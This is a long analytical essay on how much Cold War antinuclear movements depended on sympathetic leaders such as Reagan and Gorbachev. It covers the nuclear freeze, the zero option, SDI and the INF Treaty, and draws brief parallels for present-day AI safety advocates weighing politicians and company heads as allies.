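# Allies in power: what antinuclear movements owed to sympathetic leaders, and what AI safety advocates can expect from theirs

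## What is an elite ally, and how could a movement's gains depend on one?

During the Cold War, citizens' movements in North America, Europe and elsewhere campaigned against nuclear weapons. Some wanted to end testing, some wanted to halt new missiles, and the nuclear abolitionists wanted to eliminate the weapons entirely. The last great wave of protest peaked in 1982 and 1983. In 1987 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed treaties under which they scrapped nuclear weapons they had already built.

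Researchers disagree about how much the protests contributed to the treaties. The historian Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, argues that the main American campaign had got what it asked for by the early 1990s. The political scientist Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, argues that the campaign's own proposal never became policy, but that the campaign did push President Ronald Reagan's administration into arms talks earlier than it had intended. Both accounts attribute much of the result to people who already held power, including Reagan, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and members of Congress. How far the movement's gains depended on such people also matters to campaigners who now want limits on artificial intelligence, because they must decide how much to rely on sympathetic politicians and company heads.

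### The missiles, the protests and the treaties

In 1976 the Soviet Union began replacing two ageing types of missile with the SS-20, which travelled by road, carried three accurate warheads and could strike Western Europe. Many in NATO saw it as a first-strike weapon. On 12 December 1979, according to the Wilson Center's history of the crisis, *Whither Pax Atomica?*, NATO ministers offered Moscow talks on limiting the SS-20. If the talks failed, they would station 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles (small pilotless jets with nuclear warheads) in Western Europe from 1983.

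That same month Randall Forsberg, a young American defence researcher, gave the speech from which the nuclear freeze campaign grew. Earlier in 1979 she had urged the scattered peace groups to unite behind a freeze and a policy of non-intervention abroad, but by December she had dropped non-intervention. Her audience already wanted the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both superpowers to stop. "It had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people," she explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*.

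Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* came out in April 1980. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union verifiably stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed to carry them. They would keep their existing weapons until they could negotiate reductions. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, the proposal rested on the view that the two arsenals were roughly equal, and that the next generation of weapons, better suited to destroying the other side's forces, would upset that balance and make war more likely in a crisis. The US government had already proposed a partial freeze in 1964, but Moscow refused it.

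Forsberg and a fellow activist drew up a plan for 1980 to 1984 that left politicians until last. The campaign would win over the peace organisations, then the big interest groups, then Middle America, before taking the issue into elections. Local enthusiasts didn't wait and put the freeze on the ballot in western Massachusetts in November 1980. It won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted.

Reagan took office two months later with plans for a large arms build-up, and his officials' talk of fighting and surviving a nuclear war drew people to the movement. In November 1981 he proposed the zero option: the United States would cancel its planned missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union removed its own. Moscow refused. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in Congress. On 12 June nearly a million people rallied in New York,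 and that autumn voters backed the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot. In October 1983 some five million people demonstrated around the world. The new missiles still began to arrive in Europe the next month, and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks about them.

Those talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power. In December 1987 he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the SS-20s, Pershing IIs and cruise missiles. START I, which Gorbachev signed with President George H. W. Bush in July 1991, cut the long-range weapons each country could use to hit the other's homeland. By then the freeze campaign had dropped out of public view. The treaties came four and eight years after the biggest demonstrations, so the demonstrations alone cannot explain them.

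### What makes someone an ally

An elite ally is a person with institutional power (a leader, legislator, official or company head) who advances a movement's goal from inside. Farah (2017), in *Performing Allyship*, a study of women's rights campaigns in Morocco, adopts a narrower definition from the sociologist Marco Giugni, in which an ally must both respond to the movement's claims and be in a position to change policy. Many sympathisers meet only the first condition. Farah also separates allies from "institutional activists", officials who belong to a movement organisation themselves. Institutional activists keep working for the cause after the movement has declined, which allies may or may not do.

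Every movement depends on people in office, because demonstrators cannot sign treaties or approve spending. The stronger claim worth testing is that a movement's gains depended on a particular ally, meaning that another person in the same office, facing the same protest, would have refused.

Knopf's research suggests that a movement depends most on who the negotiators are during serious arms control negotiations. He found that protest could do a lot to put arms control on a government's agenda, and sometimes to move one proposal to the top of it. Protest had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began, but it could matter again when a president needed the Senate's consent to a treaty.

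People in power can also help a movement grow by opposing it. *Protest Cycles and Party Politics* (Van Dyke, 2003), a study of 2,496 student protest events in the United States between 1930 and 1990, suggests that powerful opponents sometimes bring people out to protest by threatening what they care about. Reagan fits that description well. Before he became an ally, if he did, his opposition drew many people into the freeze campaign. In 1982, for example, he told a press conference that "foreign agents" had helped instigate it.

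### Four relations between a leader and a movement

A leader who does what a movement has been asking for may have agreed with it all along. In that case, protest gives the leader supporters and political cover. Knopf describes this as supplying ideas and "foot soldiers" to like-minded people inside the government. The movement may still have been necessary, because a president who is alone in an unpopular conviction can be talked out of acting on it.

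Another possibility is that the movement persuaded the leader. Knopf describes a slow, indirect route in which protest puts nuclear weapons on the agenda and officials have to prepare for talks. The meetings and briefing papers then make the leader spend time thinking about nuclear war, though they don't determine what the leader concludes.

A leader under pressure can make a concession without changing any belief. The leader is weighing votes, seats and budgets, and the concession lasts only as long as they favor it. *The Impact of Protest Movements on the Establishment* (Giugni and Bosi, 2012) gives the example of the French students of 1968, who won a reform of higher education. Revisions weakened the reform within months, once the struggle had moved from the streets back to parliament.

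The fourth possibility is that the leader borrowed the movement's language to weaken the movement. In March 1982 Reagan rejected the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution and backed a rival text by Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner. That text also called for a freeze, but only after reductions had brought both sides down to equal levels, so the American build-up could continue in the meantime.

This is usually called co-optation. Officials adopt a movement's language, or a weaker form of its demand, and so reduce its pressure. The sociologist William Gamson used the word more narrowly, applying "cooptation" to cases where a movement gets a seat at the table without concessions and "preemption" to cases where it gets concessions without the seat (Suh 2012, *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*). In *Institutionalizing Dissent*, Meyer (1993) uses the freeze to argue that American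 institutions offer movements so many easy points of entry that they break up and lose force.

A leader who borrows a movement's language can still be bound by it, however. In 1980, European campaigners published a pamphlet titled *No Cruise Missiles, No SS20s*. A year later, Washington's zero option offered much the same exchange, though many observers thought it was propaganda that Washington expected Moscow to refuse. The INF Treaty later eliminated both kinds of missile.

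### Telling the four apart

In a radio address in April 1982, five weeks after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you." A president could have said this because he had always agreed with them, because they had just persuaded him, because he feared the next election, or because he wanted them to stop protesting. Public statements are therefore nearly useless for telling the four relations apart, and so is the fact that a policy changed. Four other kinds of evidence are more useful for distinguishing them.

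| Relation | Private papers from before the protest | Timing of the decision | What aides feared | What the leader gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already agreed | The same view, in the leader's own words | Follows a chance to act, such as a willing partner abroad | The leader's own wishes | Something of value, even when the streets were quiet |
| Persuaded | A different view, or none | Follows contact with the movement's people or arguments | The leader's new advisers and ideas | Something of value, and still so after the protest faded |
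| Pressured | A different view, or none | Follows votes and polls, and departs from an earlier plan | Lost votes, seats or funds | As little as would relieve the pressure |
| Borrowed the language | A contrary view | Comes as the movement peaks | The movement's popularity | Nothing that mattered to the original programme |

Early private papers are the strongest of these, because a belief recorded before the protest cannot be a product of it. But a leader may hold a view for decades and do nothing about it until someone pressures them to act. Knopf sees some evidence of this in Reagan, in whom the freeze seems to have drawn out a "latent streak" of antinuclear feeling.

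Timing is more likely to mislead. On 31 May 1982 Reagan announced that the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) would open in June, less than twelve weeks after Kennedy and Hatfield had introduced their freeze resolution. That timing alone would be weak evidence of the movement's influence, but on Knopf's account the administration had meant to delay talks until it had modernised its nuclear forces, so there was an earlier plan that the protest could have changed. The zero option came four months before the freeze reached Congress but more than a year after mass protest began in Europe, so whether its timing suggests a movement's influence depends on which movement one means. Effects can also take anywhere from a few days to decades to appear, according to Giugni and Bosi, partly because former activists take jobs in the institutions they once protested against.

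There is solid evidence that the freeze movement worried Reagan's aides. Wittner quotes David Gergen, then the White House communications director, who recalled that many of his colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of Reagan's military plans. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that they had worried about congressional support for new weapons and about the 1984 election. McFarlane chaired a group drawn from the CIA, the Defense and State Departments and other agencies to campaign against the freeze. However, he was speaking in 1999, long after these events. Fear among aides also fits both of the last two rows of the table, because a frightened government may make concessions or may look for a way to adopt the movement's slogans.

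Acts that require a sacrifice distinguish leaders who share a movement's goals from those who only borrow its language. Reagan could endorse the Jackson-Warner text without giving up any weapon he wanted. Gorbachev did give something up when he unilaterally halted Soviet nuclear testing, since the other side had promised nothing in return. But a sacrifice doesn't show whether the leader had believed in the cause for twenty years or for six months.

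Sometimes the evidence supports two relations at once. In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a ballistic missile defence programme, and said it could make nuclear weapons obsolete. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) describes both the wish to co-opt the freeze and Reagan's sincere desire for abolition as well documented. These motives are compatible, since people often act on their beliefs when it is also convenient.

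A leader and a movement may also have been responding to the same thing, without either influencing the other. Suh cites a statistical study of the United States from 1956 to 1979 that tested whether women's movements had increased support in Congress for women's issues. The apparent link was spurious, because the growing number of women in paid work had both strengthened the movement and improved women's position. Fear of nuclear war could similarly have influenced both presidents and protesters in the early 1980s. For Giugni and Bosi, the central question in the field is whether the change would have come without the movement. Judging an ally's part means also asking whether it would have come without the leader. Some researchers suspect a joint effect, which appears only when protest coincides with allies in office, favourable public opinion or both.

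### Four questions for a possible ally

AI safety advocates are people and groups who press for limits on AI development because of its large-scale risks, such as AI helping people make weapons of mass destruction or humans losing control of very capable systems. Their milder demands include safety tests by outsiders before a company releases a system, duties to report accidents, and legal liability for harm. Others want a pause in the development of the most powerful systems. In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked for a pause of at least six months. Some advocates want an international pause with verification, which would resemble the nuclear freeze because rivals would have to stop together. But private companies build the leading AI systems, so the head of a company can halt its work on them, whereas only a government could have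 halted work on missiles.

The first of four questions about any possible ally, past or present, is what they believe. The best evidence is what they said and wrote before the cause was popular, or before they had anything to gain from it.

Elite allies often lack either the power to help a movement or the willingness to use it. Farah cites research showing that left-wing parties in Western Europe supported sympathetic movements more readily in opposition, when they could not change policy, and became more cautious once they were in government and could. A legislator in the minority, or an official without a budget, may sincerely support a movement but be able to do little for it.

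Sacrifices for the cause, such as a vote against one's own party, a lost contract or a delayed product, are better evidence of an ally than a speech. Looking for them is the quickest way to tell allies from people who have only learned the movement's vocabulary.

An elite ally can lose power through an election, a dismissal, an illness or a decision by a board of directors. If a gain exists only because that person wanted it, a successor can undo it, unless the ally has already put it into a law, a treaty or an institution that takes some effort to dismantle.

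## Did Reagan want to abolish nuclear weapons before the movement pressed him?

Reagan objected to nuclear weapons more than thirty years before the freeze campaign began. *Origins*, the first chapter of a book on Reagan's nuclear abolitionism by Paul Lettow, a historian who has served on the National Security Council staff, traces these objections to Hollywood in 1945. Reagan was then thirty-four, a film star and a liberal Democrat. By 25 August, less than three weeks after Hiroshima, he was an officer in the Hollywood branch of the American Veterans Committee, which wanted the United States to hand over its nuclear power to the United Nations. That December he agreed to read an antinuclear poem at a mass rally for the abolition of atomic weapons. He withdrew after Warner Bros. told his agent that appearing would breach his contract, but he read the poem at a dinner two days before the rally.

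This is weaker evidence than it looks, because abolition was a respectable opinion in 1945. President Truman told Congress that October that the hope of civilisation lay in renouncing the bomb by international agreement, if possible. Even Edward Teller, later the best-known champion of the hydrogen bomb, supported international control. Truman had given up on the idea by 1949. The more important question is whether Reagan still favoured abolition after he became a conservative and an anticommunist.

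Lettow (2006), in *President Reagan's Legacy and U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy*, argues that Reagan wanted to abolish nuclear weapons before the movement pressed him. In 1963 Reagan was saying that the United States should run an arms race that the Soviet Union could not afford, after which Moscow would agree to deep reductions. Lettow infers that Reagan wanted those reductions to go to zero. In 1967 Reagan visited the Livermore weapons laboratory and liked the idea of missile defence, but he didn't endorse the systems he saw there, because they used nuclear explosions to destroy incoming warheads. As governor of California he often told his aides that he hated nuclear weapons and wanted them eliminated. He also came to believe that the biblical story of Armageddon foretold a nuclear war, but that people could still prevent it.

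Conversations with loyal aides are weaker evidence than dated letters, but advisers who disagreed with Reagan also confirm that he believed in abolition. Most of his presidential advisers thought it unwise, and those who were new to him were astonished to find that he believed in it. They had no reason to invent such a belief. On 17 January 1986, two days after Gorbachev publicly proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons, Secretary of State George Shultz told his department's arms control group to start working out what a world without them would mean. He said he knew that many of them opposed the goal, but that the president didn't agree with them.

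Two documents from Reagan's presidency are often cited on this question, but neither proves as much as people claim. On 10 October 1983 Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Lawrence, Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". In the longer extract that Gizmodo reprints, he concludes that the United States must do all it can "to have a deterrent" and to see that there is never a nuclear war, which any supporter of deterrence could have written.

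The other document is his televised address of 16 January 1984. "Indeed, I support a zero option for all nuclear arms," he said, adding that he dreamed of seeing them banished from the earth (Reagan Library, 1984). Jack Matlock, the National Security Council's Soviet specialist, had been drafting the speech since November. But it was an election year, and Reagan wrote in his diary that evening that "all of us" had crafted the speech to counter Soviet propaganda about American insincerity, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on it. A private conversation that September is better evidence, because he had no television audience to impress. He took the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, aside at the White House and described much the same dream.

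### Treaties, hawks and the build-up

Before he became president, Reagan had opposed every arms control agreement between Washington and Moscow (Launer 2025, *The Perfect as the Enemy of the Good*). He belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish group that led the resistance to President Jimmy Carter's arms control efforts. By November 1981, according to Wittner's essay in Boston Review, 32 of its members, including Reagan, were serving in the administration. One of them, Eugene Rostow, ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and called the experience of the previous two strategic arms treaties "painful and unsatisfactory". Another member, the assistant secretary of defence Richard Perle, told the press that he did not believe treaties with the Soviet Union would produce a safer world.

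Reagan's first budget plan would also have raised military spending from $162 billion in 1981 to $343 billion in 1986, according to *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (Peterson 2011). In August 1981 the administration announced that it would produce neutron bombs, which Carter had declined to do, and in October Reagan said that a nuclear war limited to Europe was possible.

Lettow argues that the build-up was Reagan's means of reaching abolition. Reagan disliked the treaties of the 1970s because they made each country's safety depend on its vulnerability to the other, and he expected an expensive competition to push the Soviet Union to accept real cuts. His 1963 argument supports this reading, because he had no build-up to excuse then. But the theory also let him put off negotiating for as long as he thought the United States was too weak, and it didn't require him to appoint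 people who didn't want any agreement.

The historian Stephanie Freeman, whom Launer quotes, gives a less flattering explanation of the appointments. She says Reagan trusted people, took little interest in how his aides carried out policy, and disliked confrontation, so they could ignore what he said about abolition without consequences. If she is right, Reagan believed in abolition in 1981, but his belief had almost no effect on what his government did.

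### The zero option

The protests in Europe influenced the White House before the American ones. West European leaders wanted arms talks to calm their voters. In May 1981, after a visit from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, Reagan committed to both halves of NATO's 1979 decision, the talks as well as the missiles. His officials then had to agree on a proposal, and Perle persuaded them to adopt the zero option.

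Many of the people involved later said that the proposal's designers had expected Moscow to refuse, and Wittner collects their testimony in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*. Alexander Haig, then secretary of state, had objected that the proposal was "not negotiable" and would look like a cover for the build-up. Perle recalled that his boss, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, hesitated because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it". Thomas Graham of the arms control agency called it a formula for stalemate, and Douglas MacEachin of the CIA said he knew firsthand that some of its designers had wanted a proposal Moscow would reject. The presidential directive that made it policy gave the negotiators no fallback position. Moscow would have had to scrap some 1,100 missiles in return for a promise about American missiles that were not yet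 in Europe.

Other officials denied this. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* goes further and treats later events as proof that the sceptics were wrong, but Gorbachev's consent in 1987 doesn't show what Perle expected in 1981. The evidence about Reagan himself is more useful. The State Department had offered him a "zero plus" plan that left each side up to 100 launchers. Peterson finds that he preferred zero partly because it was simpler to sell and partly because he thought negotiations should reduce weapons, not just slow their growth as earlier ones had.

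Reagan probably meant the zero option more sincerely than the men who wrote it, though by March 1983 Shultz had persuaded him to shelve it and offer equal numbers instead. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that the proposal "sprang out of the realities of nuclear politics in Western Europe", and he mentioned the thousands of people in the streets. On the night Reagan announced it, Richard Burt of the State Department was having a drink with Mary Kaldor, a leading British campaigner. He told her, chuckling, that the administration had got the idea from her movement's banners.

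### Fighting the freeze, and sounding like it

The administration took longer to notice the American movement. *The SDI* (Santese, 2023), which draws on White House files, dates the White House's alarm to the spring of 1982, when the freeze resolution arrived in Congress. Reagan's first replies were inconsistent. He said in Oklahoma City on 16 March that a freeze did not go far enough, then told a news conference on 31 March that it would lock in a Soviet "margin of superiority".

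On 16 April Red Cavaney, who dealt with outside groups for the White House, warned that it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise the antinuclear campaign completely and advised against mocking people whose views might be rooted in morality. The next day, in the radio address in which he told protesters that he was with them, Reagan also said for the first time that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". On 22 April William Clark, the national security adviser, asked the president's three senior aides for a coordinated effort to present Reagan as a peacemaker. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that another aide, James Cicconi, argued that the White House would not co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the movement's language.

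McFarlane's interdepartmental group, called the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group in the files, supplied the speakers. He told officials and their deputies to make at least four appearances within thirty days, spread over fourteen large media markets. At every stop they had to address a college, a civic group, a drive-time radio audience and a talk show. This went on for about a year. Other officials tried to split the coalition. They hoped that abortion, which someone in the administration called a "public relations goldmine", would divide the Catholic bishops, who had endorsed the freeze. They also counted on evangelical Christians, but evangelicals, like other Americans, favoured the freeze by three to one. On Reagan's claim about foreign agents, an FBI report declassified in March 1983 found that the Kremlin did not directly control or manipulate the movement.

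A change of policy accompanied the publicity. On 9 May 1982, at Eureka College in Illinois, Reagan set out his proposal for the coming strategic arms talks. Santese concludes from the files that Reagan had to announce it before finishing his build-up, which agrees with Knopf's account. McFarlane later said that the administration needed "an arms control policy worthy of the name" to get money for weapons out of Congress.

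In July 1982 Terry Dolan, who ran a conservative campaign fund, complained to the White House that it had failed to co-opt the peace movement and that "the 'peace' movement has co-opted the administration." He exaggerated, since Reagan was still lobbying hard to defeat the freeze in the House. But he had noticed that when a president keeps telling people that nobody can win a nuclear war, his own officials find it harder to plan for winning one.

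The worry lasted into 1984. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted the re-election plan, recalled that public fear of nuclear war was "a huge vulnerability" and that in June and July the campaign thought Walter Mondale, the Democratic candidate and a supporter of the freeze, was close enough to overtake Reagan. When Mondale attacked Reagan for never having met a Soviet leader, Reagan invited Gromyko to Washington. Reagan then won 49 states. Peterson takes this as a sign that the movement had lost its force before the election, while Wittner would say that Reagan won because he had adapted to it, and the result fits both readings. Shultz still seemed to feel the pressure after the election, when he warned Reagan that Congress would not support key weapons without meaningful negotiations.

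### Reagan's own road to abolition

Lettow sets out the reasoning behind SDI, the missile defence research programme Reagan announced on 23 March 1983. If a defence could stop ballistic missiles, governments would have less reason to keep them and would be readier to negotiate them away. A deal with the Soviet Union would lead to deals with the other nuclear powers, and eventually to the abolition of all nuclear weapons. The United States would share the defence, so every country would still have some protection once nuclear weapons were gone. None of Reagan's advisers believed in this plan. Shultz wanted to trade SDI for cuts in Soviet missiles, and the Pentagon wanted to develop it to strengthen deterrence.

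Historians disagree about why Reagan announced his missile defence plan when he did. Lettow points out that Reagan had been interested in missile defence since 1967, and that he kept the State and Defense Departments out of the preparations because he expected them to obstruct the plan. Santese, following the journalist Frances FitzGerald, stresses the politics of that month. The House had begun debating the freeze a week earlier, Congress was due to vote again on the MX in May, and the White House group had been advising Reagan for a year to show that he shared the public's fears. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), 80 percent of the speech's 4,500 words argued for rearmament rather than missile defence.

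At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, after the freeze campaign had declined, Reagan refused to confine SDI to the laboratory and so lost an agreement with Gorbachev to abolish nuclear weapons. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere about SDI and did not see it only as a way to beat the campaign. He may still have timed its announcement for political reasons.

Most of the movement opposed Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). A country that trusts its missile defences might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would probably build more missiles to get through them. The freeze campaign argued that SDI would carry the arms race into space, break the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences and wreck the negotiations. But the organisers found it hard to rouse people against a research project. They included SDI in their fact sheets but held no public events devoted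 to it. Gallup last asked about the freeze in September 1984 and from then on asked about SDI. Maar concludes that SDI let the White House steal the campaign's momentum. Reagan shared the campaigners' goal of a world without nuclear weapons, but he did the campaign more harm than most of its declared enemies. Freeman notes that the campaign's members never considered him an ally, even when he later pursued large reductions.

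### Conviction, fear, pressure or strength

Lettow's account provides the best documentary evidence of what Reagan wanted. It is weaker on timing, because a belief Reagan had held since 1945 cannot by itself explain why his policy changed between 1981 and 1984. Lettow would reply that Reagan was waiting for American strength and a flexible Soviet leader, but the zero option and the strategic talks came before he had either, so something else must have hurried him. Maar similarly complains that books on Reagan the abolitionist neglect domestic politics and overlook the fact that his own build-up created the movement.

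The political scientist Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that Reagan changed course because he came to fear war in the autumn of 1983. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, also writes of a "stark reversal" that autumn. The dates offer some support for this view. Reagan watched the film *The Day After* on 10 October. Weinberger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff briefed him on 18 November, according to the Reagan Foundation's notes to his diary, and Fischer identifies the subject as American plans for nuclear war. The next day, senior officials discussed the need for the speech he gave in January 1984.

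However, Matlock recalled that when the White House hired him some months before, it told him the president had decided it was time to negotiate. Reagan's line that a nuclear war cannot be won was already eighteen months old. Freeman claims that the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner that September also made Reagan think harder about nuclear war, but Launer objects that she offers no evidence. Fear may well have made Reagan's tone more urgent that winter, but he already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and was moving towards talks.

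Wittner's case for public pressure is strong for 1981 to 1984, because so many officials told him they had acted under it. It's weaker for the INF Treaty of 1987, which came long after the marches had ended. Peterson criticises him for giving the movement credit without acknowledging that it failed to influence policy in Reagan's second term. Wittner answers that the earlier pressure had left the administration with a public commitment. Some officials had designed the zero option for Moscow to refuse, but Shultz thought that backing away from it once Moscow was willing to accept would have been "political dynamite".

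George H. W. Bush gave the opposite explanation during his 1992 campaign. "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd," he said, and credited peace through strength. Wittner counts the historian John Lewis Gaddis among the supporters of this view, though Gaddis also praised Lettow's book for showing Reagan to be a visionary strategist, according to The Reagan Vision's *Best Books on Reagan's Nuclear Policy*. The two positions are compatible, since Lettow argues that Reagan used strength to pursue the abolition of nuclear weapons. The argument from strength fits the missiles in Europe fairly well, because Washington had something to trade once the American missiles had arrived. It fits long-range weapons poorly, because Congress paid for only fifty of the two hundred MX missiles that the administration wanted. Shultz later said that the inability to deploy land-based missiles had been a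 strong argument for pushing the strategic talks. Gorbachev and two of his senior colleagues also denied that American military might had intimidated them.

Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* (2023) credits both Reagan's own conviction and pressure from the movement. According to her publisher, Penn Press, the book argues that abolitionists in the streets and in government together shifted both superpowers from limiting nuclear arms to reducing them. Vivek Thangam, reviewing the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, writes that Reagan and his advisers were divided, and that the protests changed the political conditions the advisers worked under until they conceded that reducing nuclear weapons was a worthy goal.

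Among Freeman's reviewers, Thangam finds some of the causal links hard to prove, and Launer thinks she neglects the failing Soviet economy and the cost of the Chernobyl disaster. Colbourn (2024), in *Ideas, Influence, and Impact*, notes that Freeman acknowledges how complicated the causes were. But most of these criticisms concern Gorbachev and the end of the Cold War in Europe, and Launer agrees that ideas drove Reagan. Freeman's account also fits the White House files better than its rivals do. Reagan wanted abolition before anyone marched for a freeze, but his government did nothing about it until protest, allied governments and Congress made it politically difficult to refuse to negotiate. The movement had much less effect on his beliefs than on his staff's ability to keep ignoring them.

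### What a conservative could get through the Senate

The INF Treaty still needed the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and the attack on it came from Reagan's own side. The Conservative Caucus took out full-page advertisements calling it appeasement. Robert Dole, the Senate Republican leader, said he didn't trust Gorbachev and accused Reagan of "stuffing this treaty down the throats of our allies". The charge had some truth, since the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, had gone along with the zero option hoping Moscow would never accept it, and Washington had to press her government and West Germany's. At the Senate hearings, the conservative Jesse Helms accused the administration of misrepresenting the treaty. Shultz reported to Reagan that "the real opposition was all from the GOP side".

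Reagan didn't give way, and on 27 May 1988 the Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, with Dole voting for it and Helms against.

Carter had fared very differently nine years earlier with the SALT II treaty, which he signed in June 1979. Conservatives in Congress fought it so bitterly that the Senate was unlikely to approve it even before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter withdrew it from consideration after the invasion. Reagan and the Committee on the Present Danger were among its opponents. A Democratic president who negotiated the INF Treaty could have counted on most Democrats but would have needed at least a dozen Republicans, and Reagan, or someone like him, would have been telling them to vote no. Because Reagan sponsored the treaty himself, its opponents lost the person best able to lead them, and they could hardly persuade the public that he was soft on communism.

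This comparison is only suggestive. SALT II capped arsenals at high levels, while the INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles and required the Soviet Union to destroy more of them than the United States did. Relations with Moscow were also far better in 1988 than in the winter of 1979. Some of the 93 senators who voted for the INF Treaty would have done so under any president.

The same conservatism limited what Reagan would deliver. He could overcome the right's objections to disarmament when he wanted it, but he did not want a freeze or any restriction on SDI. He fought the freeze throughout its time before Congress. He left office in January 1989 with the strategic arms treaty unfinished.

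## How did antinuclear ideas reach Gorbachev, and what did he do with them?

Unlike Reagan, Gorbachev had no early record on nuclear weapons. He made his career in a farming region. According to the historian Vladislav Zubok in Boston Review, he first dealt with nuclear questions after he became a full member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, in 1980. Even then, the general secretary and the defence minister kept the details to themselves. When Gorbachev became general secretary in March 1985, he knew little about the arsenal he now controlled.

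Gorbachev had few settled opinions about nuclear weapons, so persuasion is a likelier explanation for his views than for Reagan's. He did have strong feelings about them. In 1994 he recalled a drill in which officers simulated a missile attack and waited for him to order retaliation. He recalled telling them that he would not press the button "even for training purposes". TheAccount is a retired leader's and it flatters him, but it fits Zubok's view that moral revulsion kept him from learning more about the weapons than he had to.

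### What was new in new thinking

New thinking was Gorbachev's doctrine that security in the nuclear age is mutual and that no country can become secure by matching the other side's arsenal. In *Moving to Globalization*, Holloway identifies two premises behind it, that nuclear weapons required a new approach to international politics and that interests everyone shares, such as peace, came before the interests of any class. Many people outside the Soviet Union already believed in mutual security. In Moscow, the second premise was the bigger break with existing doctrine, because Leninism put the struggle between capital and labour at the centre of international relations.

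Gorbachev developed the doctrine in stages. In late 1985, according to the political scientist Robert Legvold in Russia in Global Affairs' *Forty Years After* (2025), he claimed that Soviet security depended on mutual security. He spoke about interdependence at a party congress in February 1986, and in May he told senior diplomats in a closed meeting that nobody could win a world war or an arms race. Boris Ponomarev, the veteran head of the party's international department, complained privately that the Americans should change their thinking instead.

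Some of the vocabulary came from abroad. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto urging people to "learn to think in a new way" about war, and the American physicist Frank von Hippel believes that Gorbachev's circle took the phrase "new thinking" from it. "Common security" was the title of a 1982 report by an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme. One member, Georgi Arbatov, ran Moscow's institute for the study of the United States and later advised Gorbachev. A few Moscow analysts were already writing about "new thinking" in 1982 and 1983, when Leonid Brezhnev and then Yuri Andropov led the country.

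But one of the doctrine's main claims, that nobody could win a nuclear war, also had a Soviet source in the General Staff. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, Soviet war plans assumed that armies would advance through Europe at 150 kilometres a day. Military studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield they would advance less than 50, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation sickness. The planners kept these findings to themselves because Party doctrine required victory. Zubok says that the Politburo had also agreed since the 1970s that a nuclear war could not be won. When Gorbachev and Reagan declared this at their Geneva summit in November 1985, one of Reagan's advisers nonetheless took it for a major Soviet reversal.

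Western campaigners therefore didn't need to teach Soviet leaders that nuclear war would be a disaster. Brezhnev knew that and went on building missiles. Soviet leaders found it harder to accept that their country could safely stop matching American weapons, or even give up more than it got in return.

### The physicists and the doctors

The best-documented channel for that idea opened in 1983, because Reagan's speech on missile defence had puzzled Soviet physicists. In the late 1960s American scientists had persuaded senior Soviet colleagues that such defences would feed the arms race and that simple countermeasures would defeat them. Those conversations helped prepare the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but Reagan was now asking scientists to build them. A new body, the Committee of Soviet Scientists for the Defense of Peace Against the Nuclear Threat, wrote to the Federation of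 American Scientists (FAS) to ask whether the Americans had changed their minds. The FAS replied that they had not, and the committee invited its scientists to Moscow that November.

*Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) is a participant's account, as von Hippel chaired the FAS. His Soviet counterpart, Evgeny Velikhov, was a fusion physicist who had often visited Princeton, where von Hippel worked. Velikhov's deputies included Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Space Research Institute, and Andrei Kokoshin, a military analyst at Arbatov's institute. The Americans hoped these men had influence, but they had not yet heard of Gorbachev. They learned only after he took power that Velikhov and Sagdeev were advising him.

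Zubok writes that the Soviet leadership set up the committee to expand "controlled contacts" with Western freeze activists, and the Americans on that first trip worried that their hosts would use them for propaganda. Von Hippel stopped worrying about this after a day of meetings. He was probably right about the men he met, but their official standing also made them useful, because a dissident group with the same opinions could not have reached the general secretary.

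The physicists gave Gorbachev advice on SDI that would save him money. Richard Garwin, an American physicist and longtime critic of missile defence, had explained to them the weak points of the American plans. For example, orbiting laser stations would be easy to attack, and space-based defences could not easily distinguish warheads from lightweight decoys. In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a group that recommended an "asymmetric response", meaning cheap countermeasures in place of a Soviet SDI. Gorbachev called missile defence "sheer fantasy" in an interview with Time in September 1985, and over the next two years the Soviet Union phased out most of its own programmes.

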